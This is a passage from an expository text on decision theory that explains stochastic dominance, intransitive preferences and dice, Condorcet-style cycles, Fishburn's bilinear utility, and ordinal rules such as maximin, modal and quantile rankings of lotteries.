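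For finitely many outcomes, X dominates Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility for every strictly increasing utility function, meaning every function that gives better outcomes higher numbers. To prove this, number the tiers of outcomes from 1 (the worst) to n (the best), with utilities u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ. Let X(k) be the probability that X yields something in tier k or higher. Every result is worth at least u₁, and a result in tier k or higher also collects the step from uₖ₋₁ to uₖ. The expected utility of X is therefore u₁ plus the sum of (uₖ - uₖ₋₁)X(k) for k from 2 to n. Subtracting the same expression for Y gives

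EU(X) - EU(Y) = Σ (uₖ - uₖ₋₁)(X(k) - Y(k)).

If X dominates Y, none of the differences X(k) - Y(k) is negative and at least one is positive. Every step in utility is positive, so the sum is positive whatever the sizes of the steps.

If X doesn't dominate Y, then either all the differences are zero and the expected utilities are equal, or X(k) is smaller than Y(k) for some k. In the second case, we can make the step up to tier k equal to 1 and all the other steps tiny. The negative term then outweighs the rest of the sum, so Y has the higher expected utility under this strictly increasing utility function.

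The proof doesn't require the outcomes to be amounts; they could be job grades or medical results. *Stochastic dominance in an ordinal world* (Spector, Leshno and Ben Horin, 1996) develops dominance rules for data of this kind, because the existing rules were for variables such as income and rates of return.

Dominance depends on the ranking being transitive. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The outcomes at least as good as C are then B and C. Getting B for certain therefore guarantees something at least as good as C, but getting A for certain does not, so A for certain fails to dominate B for certain even though the agent prefers A to B. *Stochastic Dominance Without Transitive Preferences* proposes a replacement that works for such agents and agrees with the usual relation when preferences are transitive.

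Gaps in the ranking cause a different problem. Suppose someone can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a poet, even if $1 is added to either. The first gamble makes them a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The second makes them a poet with an extra $1 on heads and a lawyer with an extra $1 on tails. The second gamble dominates the first, but however the coin lands, they don't prefer its result to the first gamble's. Some philosophers conclude that they needn't prefer the second gamble. Francis and Gustafsson disagree, arguing that both gambles give the same chances of a fulfilling career and the second pays more. The dispute can't arise with a complete ranking, because anyone who ranks the two careers, or finds them equally good, would prefer the second gamble's result on at least one side of the coin.

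### How many pairs are left open

With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the lotteries that give A, B or C for certain. Suppose we draw two lotteries, X and Y, uniformly at random from this triangle. For each outcome, we subtract its probability under Y from its probability under X. The three differences add up to zero, and with probability 1 none of them is exactly zero, so two have the same sign and the third has the opposite sign.

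If the odd one out is A or C, one lottery has a higher chance of A and a lower chance of C than the other, so it dominates. If the odd one out is B, one lottery has a higher chance of both A and C, and neither dominates. The triangle is symmetric in its corners, so each outcome is the odd one out in a third of the pairs, and dominance ranks two thirds of them.

Dominance ranks a smaller share of lottery pairs as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose we list n outcomes from best to worst and keep a running total of X's probability minus Y's for each outcome. X dominates Y if the total stays above zero until it returns to zero at the last outcome. If we arrange the differences in a circle, then, barring ties, exactly one starting point, just after the total reaches its lowest value, keeps the total above zero until the circle is complete. When the lotteries are drawn at random, with all outcomes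 treated alike, each of the n starting points is equally likely to be the actual one, so X dominates Y with probability 1/n. Y dominates X with the same probability, so dominance ranks 2/n of the pairs, which is half for four outcomes and a fifth for ten. Real choices aren't random draws, so these figures measure how much the ranking of outcomes determines, not how often people face a pair it leaves unranked.

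In the open cases, which lottery is better depends on the utilities. Lottery L from the earlier construction gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and lottery M gives them with probabilities 0.42, 0.1 and 0.48. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, L has the higher expected utility exactly when u(B) is above 0.55. The agent in that example had u(B) = 0.6 and preferred L, but an agent with the same ranking and u(B) = 0.5 would prefer M. Some rules decide such cases from the order of the outcomes, without utilities, for instance by comparing the lotteries' worst or median outcomes, or by choosing the lottery more likely to turn out better. But each rule adds a principle that the ranking doesn't contain.

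Uncertainty about everything else in an agent's life can shrink the set of lottery pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Considered alone, an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1 doesn't dominate refusing the bet, because it might lose money. But suppose the agent's other wealth is very uncertain, with probabilities that decrease slowly towards both extremes. For any target level of final wealth, the bet helps if it wins and the other wealth falls short by up to $2, and hurts if it loses and the other wealth exceeds the target by less than $1. The first range is twice as wide, and the probabilities hardly vary over such short distances, so the bet raises the chance of reaching any given target and therefore dominates refusing.

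*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) argues that, with enough background uncertainty, many gambles that maximise expected value also stochastically dominate the alternatives, meaning that they give at least as good a chance of reaching every target and a better chance of reaching some. The argument doesn't extend to gambles that depend on very small probabilities of extreme payoffs. A one-in-a-million chance of a fortune can raise the chance of reaching any target by at most one in a million, and losing the stake may easily lower it by more. The argument also requires outcomes that are totals, such as wealth or the amount of value in the world, so that the gamble's result can be added to the background, and it therefore doesn't apply if all we have is a ranking of A, B and C.

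### An agent that likes a 37% chance best

An agent that ranks every lottery, and not just the outcomes, can have preferences as odd as the earlier preference for chances close to 40%. Suppose a function gives each lottery a number, and the agent prefers lotteries with higher numbers. Of any two numbers, one is higher or they are equal, and "at least as high as" is transitive, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive however erratic the function is.

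With only two outcomes, a prize and nothing, each lottery is just a chance p of winning. Suppose an agent's score for a lottery rises steadily from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.37, then falls steadily to 0.5 at p = 1. This agent prefers the prize to nothing, but it likes a 37% chance of the prize best, so it would trade a certain prize for that chance. It finds the certain prize exactly as good as an 18.5% chance. Offered chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, it takes 50%, and without that option it takes 90%. Its choices from every menu follow one ranking, so a money pump that exploits cyclic preferences doesn't work on it.

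The agent satisfies the first axiom but violates stochastic dominance, since a certain prize dominates a 37% chance of the same prize. A more extreme agent might rank the certain prize first, no prize last, and all other chances by the third decimal digit of their probability, with higher digits ranked higher. It would rank a 0.9% chance of the prize (0.009) as high as a 37.9% chance (0.379), and far above a 38% chance (0.380).

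Independence rules out both agents because it requires an agent always to prefer a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one, as in the earlier comparison of a 0.50 chance with a 0.48 chance.

The first axiom does not determine how a ranking of outcomes extends to lotteries, because it places no condition on probabilities. If we shuffled the lotteries in a complete and transitive ranking, the result would still be complete and transitive. The axiom therefore doesn't tie a lottery's rank to the ranks of its prizes, or even to the rank of another lottery whose probabilities differ by a fraction of a percent.

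When only the first axiom holds, every lottery needs its own place in the ranking. For an expected utility maximiser with three outcomes in a known order, one number, u(B), determines every preference. Without the other axioms, there are 5,151 lotteries to rank over the same outcomes, even if we count only those whose probabilities are whole percentages. Working out an agent's ranking of them can take more than 56,000 questions about pairs, even if the agent never finds two equally good.

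An observer who sees the agent choose X over Y and Y over Z can use transitivity to predict that it will choose X over Z, but a single choice predicts nothing about any other pair. After watching the agent take a 90% chance over an 80% chance, and an 80% chance over a 70% chance, the observer still can't tell whether it would take a 70% chance over a 60% one.

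## Choosing the option more likely to turn out better

An agent that knows only the order of the outcomes can still compare two options by asking which is more likely to give the better result. In one independent draw from each of the earlier lotteries L and M, M gives the better outcome with probability 0.366 and L with probability 0.356, and otherwise they tie. Under this rule, the agent prefers M without needing to know how far B lies from A or C.

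The rule uses nothing but a ranking of outcomes and some probabilities, but the preferences it produces often violate the first axiom.

### A cycle among three copies of one lottery

Suppose there are three equally likely states of the world, and write (A, B, C) for a gamble that gives A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. It must compare (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B), the gambles Gustafsson used in his argument about ties.

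(A, B, C) gives a better result than (B, C, A) in states 1 and 2. (B, C, A) gives a better result than (C, A, B) in states 1 and 3, and (C, A, B) gives a better result than (A, B, C) in states 2 and 3. Each gamble beats the next with probability 2/3, so the agent's preferences form a cycle.

All three gambles give A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, so in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory they are the same lottery. The rule depends on which outcome of one gamble occurs with which outcome of another, and a lottery doesn't include that information.

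As a result, the rule can conflict with stochastic dominance. Let A be $100, B be $40 and C be nothing, and charge $1 for the first gamble, which makes it ($99, $39, -$1). It still pays more than the second gamble, ($40, $0, $100), in states 1 and 2, so the agent would pay the dollar to swap the second for the first, even though this leaves it with the same chances as before and $1 less in every case.

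The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the same pattern in elections in 1785. If three voters rank three candidates 1-2-3, 3-1-2 and 2-3-1, then most prefer candidate 1 to 2, most prefer 2 to 3, and most prefer 3 to 1. The three gambles finish in these same orders in states 1, 2 and 3. The states correspond to voters, the gambles to candidates, and a state's probability to its number of votes. *The voting paradox … with a single voter* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) uses this parallel to defend cyclic choices by individuals.

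A single fair coin can break transitivity, but it can't produce a cycle of strict preferences. Here (A, C) means A on heads and C on tails. The agent finds (A, C) exactly as good as getting B for certain, because each gives the better result on one side of the coin. It finds (B, A) exactly as good as (A, C) for the same reason. But it prefers (B, A) to getting B for certain, because the two are equal on heads and (B, A) is better on tails.

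### Dice that beat one another

If the agent always treats the options as independent, the two lotteries alone determine the chance that one beats the other. The rule then agrees with stochastic dominance, because a lottery is as likely to beat an independent copy of itself as to lose to it, and a lottery that dominates it is more likely to beat that copy than to lose to it.

Cycles can still occur, as these three-sided dice show:

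| Die | Faces | Opponent | Winning combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 9 | Die 2 | 9 beats 1, 6 and 8; 4 beats 1; 2 beats 1 |
| 2 | 1, 6, 8 | Die 3 | 8 beats 3, 5 and 7; 6 beats 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | Die 1 | 7 beats 2 and 4; 5 beats 2 and 4; 3 beats 2 |

Each die wins in five of the nine equally likely combinations, although all three dice average 5. Their faces are the columns of a three-by-three magic square, in which every row and column adds up to 15. The rows, {2, 7, 6}, {9, 5, 1} and {4, 3, 8}, also form a cycle, with the same probability of 5/9. In *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020) trace the row cycle to work by Moon and Moser.

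The Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła discovered the paradox in 1959 and applied it to testing the strength of steel bars. A bar of type 1 may be more likely than not to be stronger than one of type 2, type 2 than type 3, and type 3 than type 1. Their short note doesn't mention dice, as Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013) point out in *Intransitive Dice*. The statistician Bradley Efron later invented a set of four dice in which each beats the next with probability 2/3, and Martin Gardner made them famous in *Scientific American* in 1970. Colin Blyth brought the paradox into the debate about rational choice in 1972.

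*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) gives a financial example. Portfolio P pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio Q pays $3 million for certain. Portfolio R pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. P beats Q with probability 2/3, and Q beats R with the same probability. R beats P when R pays $5 million, or when R pays $2 million and P pays $1 million, which has a total probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

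We can raise the lowest winning probability in this cycle by changing the odds. Let P pay $4 million with probability q, and let R pay $2 million with probability q. P then beats Q with probability q, Q beats R with probability q, and R beats P with probability 1 - q². These probabilities are equal when q² + q = 1, which makes q about 0.618. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand report that no cycle of three independent options can have all three probabilities above this value. For four options the limit is 2/3, which Efron's dice reach, and for longer cycles it rises towards 3/4. An agent that preferred one independent option to another only when the first had at least a 3/4 chance of beating the second would therefore never have a cycle of strict preferences, though it would have no preference between many pairs.

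Gambles that depend on the same states have no such limit. If we assign a hundred outcomes, in order of rank, to a hundred equally likely states, and shift the outcomes along by one state for each new gamble, every gamble beats the next in 99 states out of 100.

Equal averages don't cause the paradox, since a small bonus to one die would change its average without changing how its faces rank against those of the other dice. A difference in spread doesn't cause it either. *Nontransitivity in Trybula triplets* (Yakusheva, 2026) studies a family of examples by Trybuła in which all three options have the same mean and variance.

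With only three possible outcomes, independent lotteries cannot form a cycle. Let a be a lottery's chance of the best outcome and c its chance of the worst. The probability that X beats Y, minus the probability that Y beats X, works out as

(1 - c of X)(1 - a of Y) - (1 - c of Y)(1 - a of X).

So X wins exactly when it has the higher ratio of (1 - c) to (1 - a), the chance of avoiding the worst outcome divided by the chance of missing the best. (A lottery certain to give the best outcome ranks above all others.) The ratio is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for L and 0.52/0.58, or about 0.897, for M, so M wins. Because the rule gives each lottery a single score, its ranking is complete and transitive.

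That ranking still violates independence. The agent prefers a 55% chance of A, with C otherwise, to B for certain. Mixing each option with an even chance of C leaves a 27.5% chance of A in the first and a 50% chance of B in the second, with C otherwise in both. The first now turns out better with probability 0.275 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.725 = 0.3625, so the agent's preference reverses.

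### What ordinal invariance requires

Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, investigated whether the rule would work with some other notion of "more likely" and obtained the first negative results. They developed the argument with Patrice Perny in *Qualitative decision theory*.

Their central axiom is ordinal invariance. Suppose gamble f′ is better than gamble g′ in exactly the states where gamble f is better than gamble g, and worse in exactly the states where f is worse. Then the agent must prefer f′ to g′ if and only if it prefers f to g. For example, if it prefers ($100, $0) to ($1, $5), it must also prefer ($2, $0) to ($1, $1,000,000), because in both pairs the first gamble is better in state 1 and worse in state 2.

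Suppose the agent can compare all sure outcomes, and its preferences between them don't change from state to state. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 1999) shows that such an agent satisfies ordinal invariance exactly when it compares gambles by which is at least as good in the more likely set of states, for some definition of "more likely".

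Transitivity limits it much further. Divide the states into any three events, each with a positive probability, and consider the gambles (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B) on them. If each event is less likely than the other two combined, the gambles form a cycle, because each beats the next on two events. If one event is exactly as likely as the other two combined, say with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then the first gamble beats the second, the second beats the third, and the first and third tie, which also violates transitivity. So one event must be more likely than the other two combined.

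The same must be true when the three events leave out some of the states, since the gambles can give equal outcomes in those states. No two states can be equally likely, because the coin example would then apply to them. If we start with the least likely states and add one more each time, we find that every state must be more likely than all the less likely states combined.

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 meet this condition, because 0.6 is more than 0.4 and 0.3 is more than 0.1. On these states, (A, B, C) beats (B, C, A) by 0.9 to 0.1, (B, C, A) beats (C, A, B) by 0.7 to 0.3, and (A, B, C) beats (C, A, B) by 0.6 to 0.4. The cycle is gone, but only because the agent now compares gambles lexicographically, starting with the most likely state. It would prefer ($1,001, $0, $0) to a certain $1,000, accepting a 40% chance of getting nothing to gain one dollar in the most likely state.

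Few sets of probabilities fit this pattern. With ten states, the least likely must have a probability below 1/512. Even an irrelevant coin toss breaks the pattern. It splits the 0.6 state into two states of 0.3, and gambles that depend on the coin then violate transitivity again. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows lotteries with any probabilities, so their agent can't rely on this exception.

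Fargier and Perny also consider a weaker requirement, under which strict preference must be transitive but ties need not be. If there are at least three ranks of outcome, the agent then prefers any gamble that is better in every state in a particular set, and has no strict preference between two gambles when each is better in some state in that set. If a hundred states are all equally plausible, the set contains all of them, so the agent has no strict preference between two gambles even when one is better in 99 states and the other in only one.

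*Qualitative decision theory* shows that this structure fits a different measure of uncertainty, comparative possibility, which it credits to Lewis. Under this measure, a set of states is only as plausible as its most plausible member, so many unlikely states never add up to a likely event. This removes the cycles, because two events combined can't outweigh a third that is more plausible than either. But according to the paper, the resulting rules are sometimes indecisive and sometimes overconfident.

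These results resemble Arrow's theorem on voting, which says that any voting system meeting a few mild conditions either fails to give a transitive ranking or makes one voter a dictator. One of those conditions is that the system ranks each pair of candidates only by how voters rank that pair. In the results here, the most likely state has the dictator's role.

### Only three sizes of difference

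In *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005) explain, without assuming transitivity, what sets the rule apart from expected utility. In their general model, the agent assigns a number to the difference between two gambles' outcomes in each state, then combines these numbers to compare the gambles overall. Swapping the two outcomes reverses the sign of the number, and a larger difference in a gamble's favour never counts against it.

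Both expected utility and the likelier-to-be-better rule fit this model. An expected utility maximiser with three outcomes can treat getting A instead of C as a larger gain than getting A instead of B. Under the likelier-to-be-better rule, the difference between two outcomes can take only three values, one each for better, equal and worse. Bouyssou and Pirlot prove that this restriction characterises the rule within their model.

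The rule therefore assigns sizes to the gaps between outcomes rather than leaving them unmeasured. It counts the steps from A to B and from B to C as equal, and the step from A to C as no larger than either.

Fishburn developed a theory that allows gaps of different sizes but still permits cycles. He assigns a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes, positive if the agent prefers x to y, with φ(y, x) = -φ(x, y). The agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y when

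Σ Σ X(x)Y(y)φ(x, y) > 0,

where the sums run over all pairs of outcomes. He calls this skew-symmetric bilinear utility. "Skew-symmetric" refers to the change of sign, and "bilinear" means that if either lottery is a mixture, the total is the matching average of the totals for its parts.

If φ(x, y) is u(x) - u(y), the total is the difference in expected utility. If φ is always 1, 0 or -1, the total is the probability that X beats Y minus the probability that Y beats X, which gives the likelier-to-be-better rule for independent options. Other choices of φ lie between these or go beyond them, for instance by giving large differences more than proportional weight, as someone who dreads regret might. For gambles that depend on the same states, Fishburn uses a companion theory that sums φ across states, weighted by each state's probability. He accepts reducing prospects to their final probabilities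 only when the events behind them are causally independent.

An agent with a cycle can choose a mixture when all three options are available, even though it prefers another option to each one. Fishburn gives this solution and credits it to Germain Kreweras. With the three portfolios, the agent can take P with probability 3/7, Q with probability 1/7 and R with probability 3/7. Compared with P, this mixture gains 3/7 × 1/9 from its chance of R and loses 1/7 × 1/3 from its chance of Q, and these are equal. The gains and losses against Q and R also cancel, so the agent doesn't prefer any of the portfolios, or any other mixture of them, to this mixture.

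The agent can choose the mixture, but it won't be content with what it draws. If it draws P, for example, it would rather have R and would pay a little to swap.

### Can a cycle be reasonable?

Fishburn thinks that a reasonable person can have cyclic preferences. He cites a study by Kenneth May, who asked 62 college students to choose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
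|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all of them preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would have produced about eight cycles in each direction. May proposed that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. This is the rule of choosing the option more likely to turn out better, with criteria in place of states.

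Fishburn agrees that it is irrational to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began, but he doubts that a sensible person who understood the scheme would take part. Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump weakens this reply, because it works on an agent that knows every offer in advance. Fishburn described his view of transitivity as a minority position.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *Cycles of Intransitive Choice*, discuss another drawback, which is that whoever decides the order in which the agent compares its options can control the result. To make the agent choose Q, that person can first offer P against R, and then the winner, R, against Q. Bar-Hillel and Margalit regard this as a nuisance rather than proof of irrationality. They argue that in some settings a person could be fully aware of a cycle in their choices, think it over at length and not be embarrassed by it.

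Butler and Pogrebna use the portfolios as an example of such a setting. A fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most. A broker who relies on transitivity would take P over Q and Q over R, and so choose P over R without checking, even though R is more likely to earn more than P. Butler and Pogrebna point out that businesses do offer rewards of this kind, and that theories of rational choice are presented without an exception for them. They cite Blyth in support and John Pratt as a critic who found such preferences unreasonable.

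But the broker in this story wants the reward. If we describe the outcomes as "reward" and "no reward", P gives a 2/3 chance of the reward against Q and only a 4/9 chance against R. These are different lotteries, and the broker prefers the one with the higher chance of the reward. The cycle disappears, as it did when staying at home out of cowardice counted as a separate outcome. The example shows that one can't rank portfolios without knowing the opponent, but it doesn't show that the broker has cyclic preferences between fully described options.

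An investor who keeps the returns is a better test, because the return on the rejected portfolio doesn't affect what they receive. They might still care about it if they expect to regret a bad choice, but then the description of the outcome should include the regret. Without regret or a contest, it is hard to see why a 5/9 chance of beating P should decide the choice regardless of the size of the win or loss.

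Butler and Pogrebna also looked for cycles in an experiment with 100 students at the University of Warwick, using 11 sets of three independent lotteries. In one set, X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. Here 59% of students made cyclic choices the first time and 60% the second, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Only 26% had the same cycle both times. In the other sets, between 4% and 35% of choices were cyclic.

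These results suggest that some cycles are more than noise, but they don't support the likelier-to-be-better rule as an explanation. A student following the rule would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The most common pattern in that set was the opposite cycle, Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Students who chose this way took the option less likely to give the better result each time.

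## Rankings of lotteries that use only the order of outcomes

Choosing the lottery more likely to turn out better can lead to cycles because each comparison depends on both lotteries at once. An agent can avoid cycles, still without utilities, by picking one outcome from each lottery, such as the worst or the most likely, and ranking the lotteries by those outcomes. If its ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, so is its ranking of lotteries.

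The table applies five such rules to the lotteries L and M from earlier. L gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and M gives them with probabilities 0.42, 0.1 and 0.48.

| Rule | Outcome picked from L | Outcome picked from M | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible outcome | C | C | None |
| Best possible outcome | A | A | None |
| Most likely outcome | B | C | L |
| Median | B | B | None |
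| 70% quantile | B | A | M |

All five rules satisfy the first axiom and violate independence. Under some of them, mixing both options with a third lottery can turn a preference into indifference, while under others it can reverse the preference.

### The worst case and the best case

The maximin rule ranks lotteries by the worst outcome that has a probability above zero. It ignores how likely that outcome is and all the better outcomes. A 99% chance of A with a 1% chance of C therefore ties with a 1% chance of A and a 99% chance of C, although the first lottery dominates the second. A maximin agent still respects dominance in a weak sense, because it never prefers a dominated lottery to the one that dominates it. The dominating lottery's worst outcome is always at least as good.

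Independence fails because the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that could give the worst outcome. It prefers A to B, but if C is the worst outcome, it finds a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of C exactly as good as a 99% chance of B and a 1% chance of C.

Rostek (2010) remarks in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that maximin agents would not invest or drive. But staying at home also carries some chance of a fatal accident, so maximin, taken literally, makes an agent that ranks death as the worst outcome indifferent between driving and staying at home.

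Both forms of continuity also fail. Any mixture of A and C with some chance of C ranks equal to C, and therefore below B, so only A for certain ranks above B. This means no mixture is exactly as good as B, and no mixture that gives A a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is better than B.

The maximax rule, which ranks lotteries by their best possible outcome, has the opposite faults. A 1% chance of A ties with A for certain. The agent prefers B to C, but adding a 1% chance of A to both makes the agent indifferent between them. Unless B ties with A, every mixture with some chance of A ranks above B, so no such mixture is as good as B or worse.

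Mixing never reverses a preference under either rule. The worst outcome of a mixture is the worse of its two parts' worst outcomes, so if X is at least as good as Y by the maximin rule, a mixture of X and Z is at least as good as a mixture of Y and Z with the same probabilities. The same argument applies to maximax, with best outcomes in place of worst.

### Any chance at all

An even simpler rule ranks lotteries only by whether they give any chance of A. An athlete might rank lotteries this way if A is winning an Olympic gold medal and she cares only about having been in contention for it. All lotteries with some chance of A tie at the top, and all others tie at the bottom. Unlike maximax, the rule ranks B for certain equal to C for certain. Since the first dominates the second, the rule respects dominance only in the weak sense.

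This agent appears to violate only continuity. Any chance of A, however small, is worth as much to the agent as A itself, while a lottery with no chance of A is worth much less. The rule seems to satisfy independence because a mixture contains a chance of A exactly when one of its parts does. So if X is at least as good as Y, mixing each with Z leaves X's mixture at least as good as Y's.

But independence also requires strict preferences to survive mixing. The agent prefers A to B. Mixing each with an even chance of A gives A for certain in the first case, and a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B in the second. The rule ranks these two lotteries equally, so it violates independence.

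This ranking satisfies both forms of continuity, but only because they apply to options in three different tiers and it has only two. It violates the stronger continuity axiom of Herstein and Milnor. A the chance of A falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the lottery stays as good as A for certain, but in the limit the chance is zero, which is worse.

Under a related rule, the agent fixes a critical level and maximises the probability of an outcome above it. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, calls this the utility mass model. The idea goes back at least to the statistician Harald Cramér in 1930. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that it is a special case of expected utility, with a utility of 1 for outcomes above the level and 0 for the rest.

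The utility mass rule therefore satisfies every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom while using only the order of the outcomes and the chosen level. But it reduces the outcomes to two tiers, so even an agent that started out ranking all three outcomes A, B and C must treat B as exactly as good as either A or C.

### The most likely outcome

The modal rule ranks lotteries by their most likely outcome. If several outcomes tie as most likely, we assume the agent uses the worst of them. The rule ignores every other outcome, as well as whether the most likely one has a probability of 0.35 or 0.95.

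An agent that ranks lotteries by their most likely outcome can strictly prefer a dominated lottery. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C. One lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The second dominates the first because it has the same chance of A and replaces every chance of C with a chance of B. But the most likely outcome is B in the second lottery and A in the first, where the 0.6 is split between B and C, so the agent prefers the first.

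Describing the outcomes in more detail can have the same effect. If the agent starts to care very slightly whether it gets B on a Monday or a Tuesday, a 0.6 chance of B may become two outcomes with a 0.3 chance each, and A moves to the top.

Mixing can reverse the agent's preferences. The agent prefers the lottery that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to B for certain. Suppose each option is replaced by a mixture that gives a 0.6 chance of that option and a 0.4 chance of C. The first mixture has a 0.58 chance of C, which becomes its most likely outcome. The second has a 0.6 chance of B, so the agent now prefers the second.

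The exact form of continuity fails because the most likely outcome of a mixture of A and C is always A or C, so no mixture ranks equal to B. The better-and-worse form holds for these sure outcomes, since a mixture with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C ranks above B, and one with the chances reversed ranks below it. But it can fail for lotteries with ties, such as a lottery D that gives an even chance of A or C. The agent ranks D equal to C, so it prefers A to B and B to D. Mixing any amount of A into D makes A the most likely outcome, so no such mixture is worse than B.

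### The median and other quantiles

A lottery's median is the first outcome, going from worst to best, at which the cumulative probability reaches one half. If the cumulative probability is exactly one half at some outcome, there are two possible medians, and this convention uses the lower one. Other quantiles replace one half with another level. The 70% quantile of M is A, because the worse outcomes, C and B, have a combined probability of only 0.58.

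Oil companies use quantiles when they describe a prospective well by the output it has a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of exceeding (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, 2020). Manski proposed choosing between lotteries by comparing the same quantile of each, and Rostek treats maximin and maximax as the two extremes of this family of rules.

The level takes the place of an attitude to risk. With a level above 0.3 and up to 0.48, the agent prefers L to M, because it picks B from L and C from M. With a level above 0.58 and up to 0.8, it prefers M. At all other levels, the agent is indifferent between the two.

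Manski counts M as riskier than L because M has higher chances of both the best and the worst outcome, so he doesn't need to compare their averages. Every such pair has a cut-off level below which agents never prefer the riskier lottery and above which they never prefer the safer one.

Quantile rules respect dominance only in the weak sense. Under the median rule, a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C is as good as A for certain. Manski considers this a defect and suggests breaking ties with a second quantile, then a third, and so on. If the sequence has enough quantiles to distinguish any two lotteries, the agent always prefers the dominating one.

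MacIver, in *A simple example of non-VNM total orders*, shows how the median rule violates independence. Compare a 65% chance of a prize with a 60% chance. The median result is the prize in both, so they tie. Now give each a weight of 0.75 and mix in a lottery with a 10% chance of the prize. The overall chances are

0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.5125 and 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475.

The median outcome is still the prize in the first mixture, but it is getting nothing in the second, so the agent now prefers the first. This violates independence, because the agent had no preference between the original lotteries.

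MacIver found these numbers with a computer program, and a reader explained in a comment on the post why such examples are common. As the weight on the poor lottery grows, both chances of the prize fall, and the one that started lower falls to one half first. In this example, the medians differ whenever the weight on the original lotteries is between about 0.73 and 0.8.

With three outcomes, ranked A, B, C from best to worst, the median rule can also reverse a strict preference. The agent prefers a 60% chance of A, with C otherwise, to B for certain. If both options are mixed with a 20% chance of C, the chance of A in the first falls to 48%, so its median is C. The second still has an 80% chance of B, so its median is B and the agent now prefers it. Manski's tie-breaking doesn't prevent this reversal, because neither comparison involves a tie.

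The exact form of continuity fails because a mixture of A and C has a median of A or C, never B. MacIver points out that averaging the two middle outcomes when the chances are exactly even doesn't help if the outcomes are 1, 2 and 5, since the average of 1 and 5 is 3, not 2. Averaging would also require more than the order of the outcomes.

The better-and-worse form holds for sure outcomes and for any lottery that doesn't split exactly in half. It fails for lottery D, an even chance of A or C, which was also a problem for the modal rule. The lower median of D is C, but any increase in the probability of A raises the median to A, which ranks above B.

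Because of these failures, the agent can't simplify a compound lottery by replacing each part with its median. Suppose it will receive one of three equally likely boxes. Two each have a 60% chance of containing a prize, and the third is empty. The median outcome is the prize for each of the first two boxes and nothing for the third, so the median of the three medians is the prize. But the overall chance of a prize is 40%, so the median of the whole lottery is nothing. This discrepancy can cost the agent money when it chooses in stages, although *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* describes a version that applies the quantile one stage at a time and stays consistent over time.

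### Why relabelling leaves only quantiles

Another rule based on the order of the outcomes scores each outcome by its place in the ranking, then ranks lotteries by their average score. With 2 points for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, L averages 0.9 and M averages 0.94, so the agent prefers M. This is expected utility with the scores as utilities, so it satisfies independence and continuity and always ranks the dominating lottery higher.

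But suppose we add an outcome between B and C that neither lottery can produce. A now gets 3 points, B gets 2 and C gets 0. L's average is 1.6 and M's is 1.46, so the preference reverses. The scores measure the gap between two outcomes by how many listed outcomes lie between them.

A condition called ordinal covariance excludes such rules. Suppose a rule values each lottery over amounts of money at some amount. Ordinal covariance requires that if we relabel all the amounts continuously and keep their order, the lottery's value is relabelled in the same way. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proves that quantiles are the only rules that satisfy ordinal covariance, weak respect for dominance and a semicontinuity condition, which limits how the value can jump when the probabilities change slightly.

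Ordinal covariance requires the value of a lottery with finitely many outcomes to be one of those outcomes. Suppose a rule valued an even chance of $0 or $100 at $50. We could relabel the amounts so that $50 becomes $60 while $0 and $100 stay the same. The lottery wouldn't change, so its value would still be $50, but ordinal covariance would require the value to rise to $60.

So for a lottery with two outcomes, the rule must pick either the better or the worse. Its choice can depend only on the probabilities, because relabelling can turn any two amounts into any other two while keeping their order. By dominance, raising the chance of the better outcome can't make the rule switch from the better to the worse. The rule therefore picks the better outcome when its chance is above some cut-off, and the worse outcome when it is below.

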